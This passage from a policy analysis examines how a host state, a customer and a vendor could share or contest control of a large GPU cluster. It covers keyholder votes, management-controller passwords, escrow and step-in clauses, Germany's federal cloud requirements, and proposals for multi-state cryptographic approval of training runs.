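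PTI had the keyholders' consent but might not have needed it. Davies wrote that the sites can work in an emergency without the minimum number of holders. His team considered drilling open the holders' boxes, as staff had already done for two holders who resigned. It also signed nine months of keys instead of three, in case it couldn't meet again. Davies called spreading holders around the world "basically your worst enemy" in this kind of crisis, although it protects against collusion.

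The design is mainly meant to make unauthorised access detectable, on the principle that PTI can replace a key it no longer trusts, but replacement is slow. ICANN completed only its second change of root key on 11 October 2026, about 21 months after the root servers first published the new key, and plans to revoke the old one in January 2027, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). An emergency replacement could be faster, but it would risk cutting off networks that hadn't yet installed the new key. ICANN postponed the first change by a year because of that risk.

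### Getting round the vote

A vote among keyholders binds only people who must act through the system that counts the votes. The owner in H can cut the power without any approvals. Five keyholders therefore protect T from a halt by V's remote staff, but not from one by the building's owner. A hall that two companies must unlock together would slow the owner's technicians, but not a government willing to break the door or disconnect the electricity.

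If V's firm keeps the management controller passwords, it has a more powerful way to bypass the signature checks, because it could reinstall every server without the software that performs them. An agreement that shares the scheduler but leaves these passwords with V's firm therefore gives H and T very little control.

The parties could put the management controllers behind the same gateway and store the passwords only on the gateway. H's side could still bypass the vote by resetting all 2,000 controllers by hand, but not quickly or secretly.

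Neither H nor V's firm could bypass a vote on GPU firmware, because the chip checks for NVIDIA's signature. But such a vote would need agreement from NVIDIA, and probably from customers who use the same chips elsewhere.

### Rights that a contract can add

A contract can't make a server reject a command, but it can oblige V's firm to hand over what H would need to run the cluster. Six kinds of term are relevant:

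- A step-in right lets H or its chosen company take over operation in stated circumstances, such as bankruptcy or a long interruption.
- Source-code escrow requires the vendor to deposit its code with an independent agent, who releases it if a stated event occurs. A useful deposit also includes the build tools, which turn the code into working programs.
- A surviving licence lets H keep using the software after the contract ends.
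- A notice period delays a planned withdrawal.
- Named emergency contacts give H someone with the authority and knowledge to help.
- Exit assistance obliges the old operator to train and support its replacement.

Commercial contracts for large GPU clusters are rarely public, but ICANN's contract with PTI for the internet's root functions has several comparable clauses. PTI must keep serving a customer even while ICANN is in a dispute with that customer. It can't replace its general manager, security director or conflict of interest officer without ICANN's approval. It must test its continuity plan every year and publish the results within 90 days. If ICANN chooses a new registry for the .int domain, PTI must help with the transition and hand over the current registration data. T could adapt all of these clauses to a GPU cluster. The first would be the most useful, because it would stop V's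 firm from suspending T over T's dispute with the owner in H. However, these clauses haven't been tested in a hostile separation, since ICANN and PTI are affiliated and both are in California.

### Germany's rules for federal clouds

The German government's *Requirements for Cloud Platforms in the Federal Administration* sets out in detail how to separate a vendor from an operator. The vendor supplies the cloud software, and a "federal operator", which belongs to the government, runs it in federal data centres in Germany.

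For every patch, the vendor writes and tests the new version and delivers it to a secured network area that the operator manages. Germany's BSI can review the source code. The operator decides whether to install the update, and if it refuses on security grounds, the vendor must supply a corrected version. This puts the operator in a stronger position than S3NS, which, according to Thales, can only accept or refuse updates.

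Only the operator has the power to halt or redirect the cloud. The vendor must have no technical means to limit the cloud's functions or interfere with how customers use it. The software can't depend on outside licence servers, and the cloud has to work when its only connection is to the German government's network. For emergency support, the operator can give the vendor temporary access over a connection that the government controls.

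Other clauses cover a possible separation from the vendor. At the time of purchase, the vendor must commit to long-term maintenance. It must also continuously supply the tools, documentation and training the operator needs. Before the government moves an important administrative procedure to the cloud, it needs a migration plan that it can complete after a service's end is announced and before the service stops. In a crisis or war, the vendor must let the government take over what it needs to run the cloud, "including material assets and German personnel".

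The document lists what the government wants from bidders and isn't a signed contract. Bidders can also meet its mandatory requirements with alternatives that give equivalent security. A vendor could therefore negotiate away much of this separation, depending on what BSI judges to be equivalent.

### When a government order overrides the contract

One German clause requires the vendor to "ensure continuous operations" at the German government's request if export rules affect the cloud. An American vendor could sign this, but it couldn't lawfully comply if the US government forbade it. Germany might win compensation in court, but that wouldn't provide a security fix. The takeover clause is more dependable because it concerns machines and people in Germany, so the German government can enforce it without the vendor's help.

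The same difference applies to the other terms, because V's government can block V's firm from future actions but can't easily take back what the firm has already delivered. The table shows whether each term would still work under an order from V, and whether it would work with a local team that can't build the vendor's software.

| Term | V's government forbids V's firm to help | H's engineers can't build the code |
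|---|---|---|
| Step-in right | Works if the machines and valid credentials are already in H | H can run the current version but not repair it |
| Source code and build tools in escrow | Works if an agent outside V has a complete, recent copy | Of little use unless H can hire someone who can build it |
| Surviving licence | Works if the software needs no renewal from V | The current version keeps running without fixes |
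| Notice period | The order can end it immediately | If V honours it, H has time to hire help or move |
| Emergency contacts | Contacts under V's law have to stop helping | They can explain the build while they are allowed to |
| Exit assistance | Stops, apart from training already given | Helps if it includes practice builds |

Notice periods are least useful against an order like the one of 12 June, which Anthropic had to obey within about 90 minutes. Spencer Fane recommends a duty to notify customers, which would still help T unless the order forbade notification.

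A step-in right depends on credentials. V's firm could deposit the certificate authority key, the controller passwords and a copy of the configuration with a trustee in H. The firm could change the passwords the next day, so the trustee would need to test them regularly, perhaps by logging in to a few randomly chosen servers each month. A trustee with working credentials could take over the cluster at any time, and V's firm might reasonably refuse to give one person that power. Splitting the deposit among five trustees, any three of whom could use it together, would reduce that risk.

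In practice, escrow fails most often because the deposit is incomplete. The code may need a particular compiler, hundreds of outside libraries and settings that only the vendor's engineers remember. To check the deposit, H's own team can build the code on a computer with no internet connection and compare the result with the version on the cluster. If they match, H has the right code and can build it, but its engineers may not understand it well enough to fix a flaw. To test this, the vendor could plant a harmless fault once a year for them to find and repair.

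Even a complete deposit wouldn't let H patch the GPUs' firmware without NVIDIA's signing key. NVIDIA would have good reason not to deposit that key, since anyone who stole it could also sign firmware for other customers' GPUs. The German requirements don't solve this, because they leave bug fixing to the vendor and give BSI the right to read the source code but not to build from it. Germany's later C3A criteria, which include a daily copy of the source code in the EU, go further.

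### Joint control by several states

Under several proposals, governments would jointly control AI chips, and the chips themselves would check for their approval. This would close the gap left by the management controllers, because reinstalling a server wouldn't remove a check built into the GPU.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would include every state that produces the most advanced AI chips, so they could require security features in all such chips. One feature would keep the chips for a large training run from working until every party had cryptographically approved the run.

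*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a similar approval for particular training runs, which could come from one government or from all or a majority of a defined group. In the version Ansari reviews, an extra processor in a tamper-proof enclosure would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and check that the rules are followed. The paper distinguishes case-by-case approval from rules that apply equally to everyone, which give less arbitrary power to whoever sets them.

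An approval could cover a fixed amount of work, as in the licences that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses. Suppose each of the example cluster's GPUs performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak. T's 60-day run would then need

16,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is more than three times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, so a joint scheme would probably cover T's run. A licence for this amount wouldn't expire during a network failure, as a 30-day licence might. T would need some extra allowance, because each restart repeats the work done since the last checkpoint. The governments also couldn't change their minds partway through unless they issued the allowance in instalments.

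*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers renewable licences because governments or an international body could use them as a "pause button" to halt AI development on chips already in use. It names forged licences as a major risk. Threshold signatures would make forgery harder, since a thief would have to steal several governments' keys.

Requiring unanimity would cause delays even among friendly governments. If five had to sign and each independently answered in time with probability 0.9, 41% of requests would be late. A majority rule would avoid most of these delays but let three states overrule the other two, and countries outside the group would still have no vote. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for such a scheme, inspects with its members' consent and can't switch off their reactors.

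These proposals also conflict with Germany's existing cloud requirements, which forbid artificial limits on hardware "by licensing or similar mechanisms". A GPU that stopped working without a licence would break that rule, whether the licence came from an international body or from NVIDIA.

The location of the machines would matter too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a central data centre that would carry out an essential part of running AI models, and says that other countries, not just the host, would have to consider it secure enough. The paper also considers restricting chips to models that an international authority has approved, but this would give confidence only if a substantial share of the world's AI chips had the controls. According to Ansari, groups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread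 across continents. These models are small by current standards, but if the method improves, developers could avoid joint control by combining older chips in many places.

No group of states has tried any of this on working chips. Ansari found no prototype of joint approval and listed basic open questions, including who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys and what happens when one doesn't answer. H, T's government and V could explore those questions now on an ordinary cluster, using a gateway that required two of their three signatures to start a large job. H could still cut the power, but the governments would learn how often they disagreed and how long a training run had to wait for approval.
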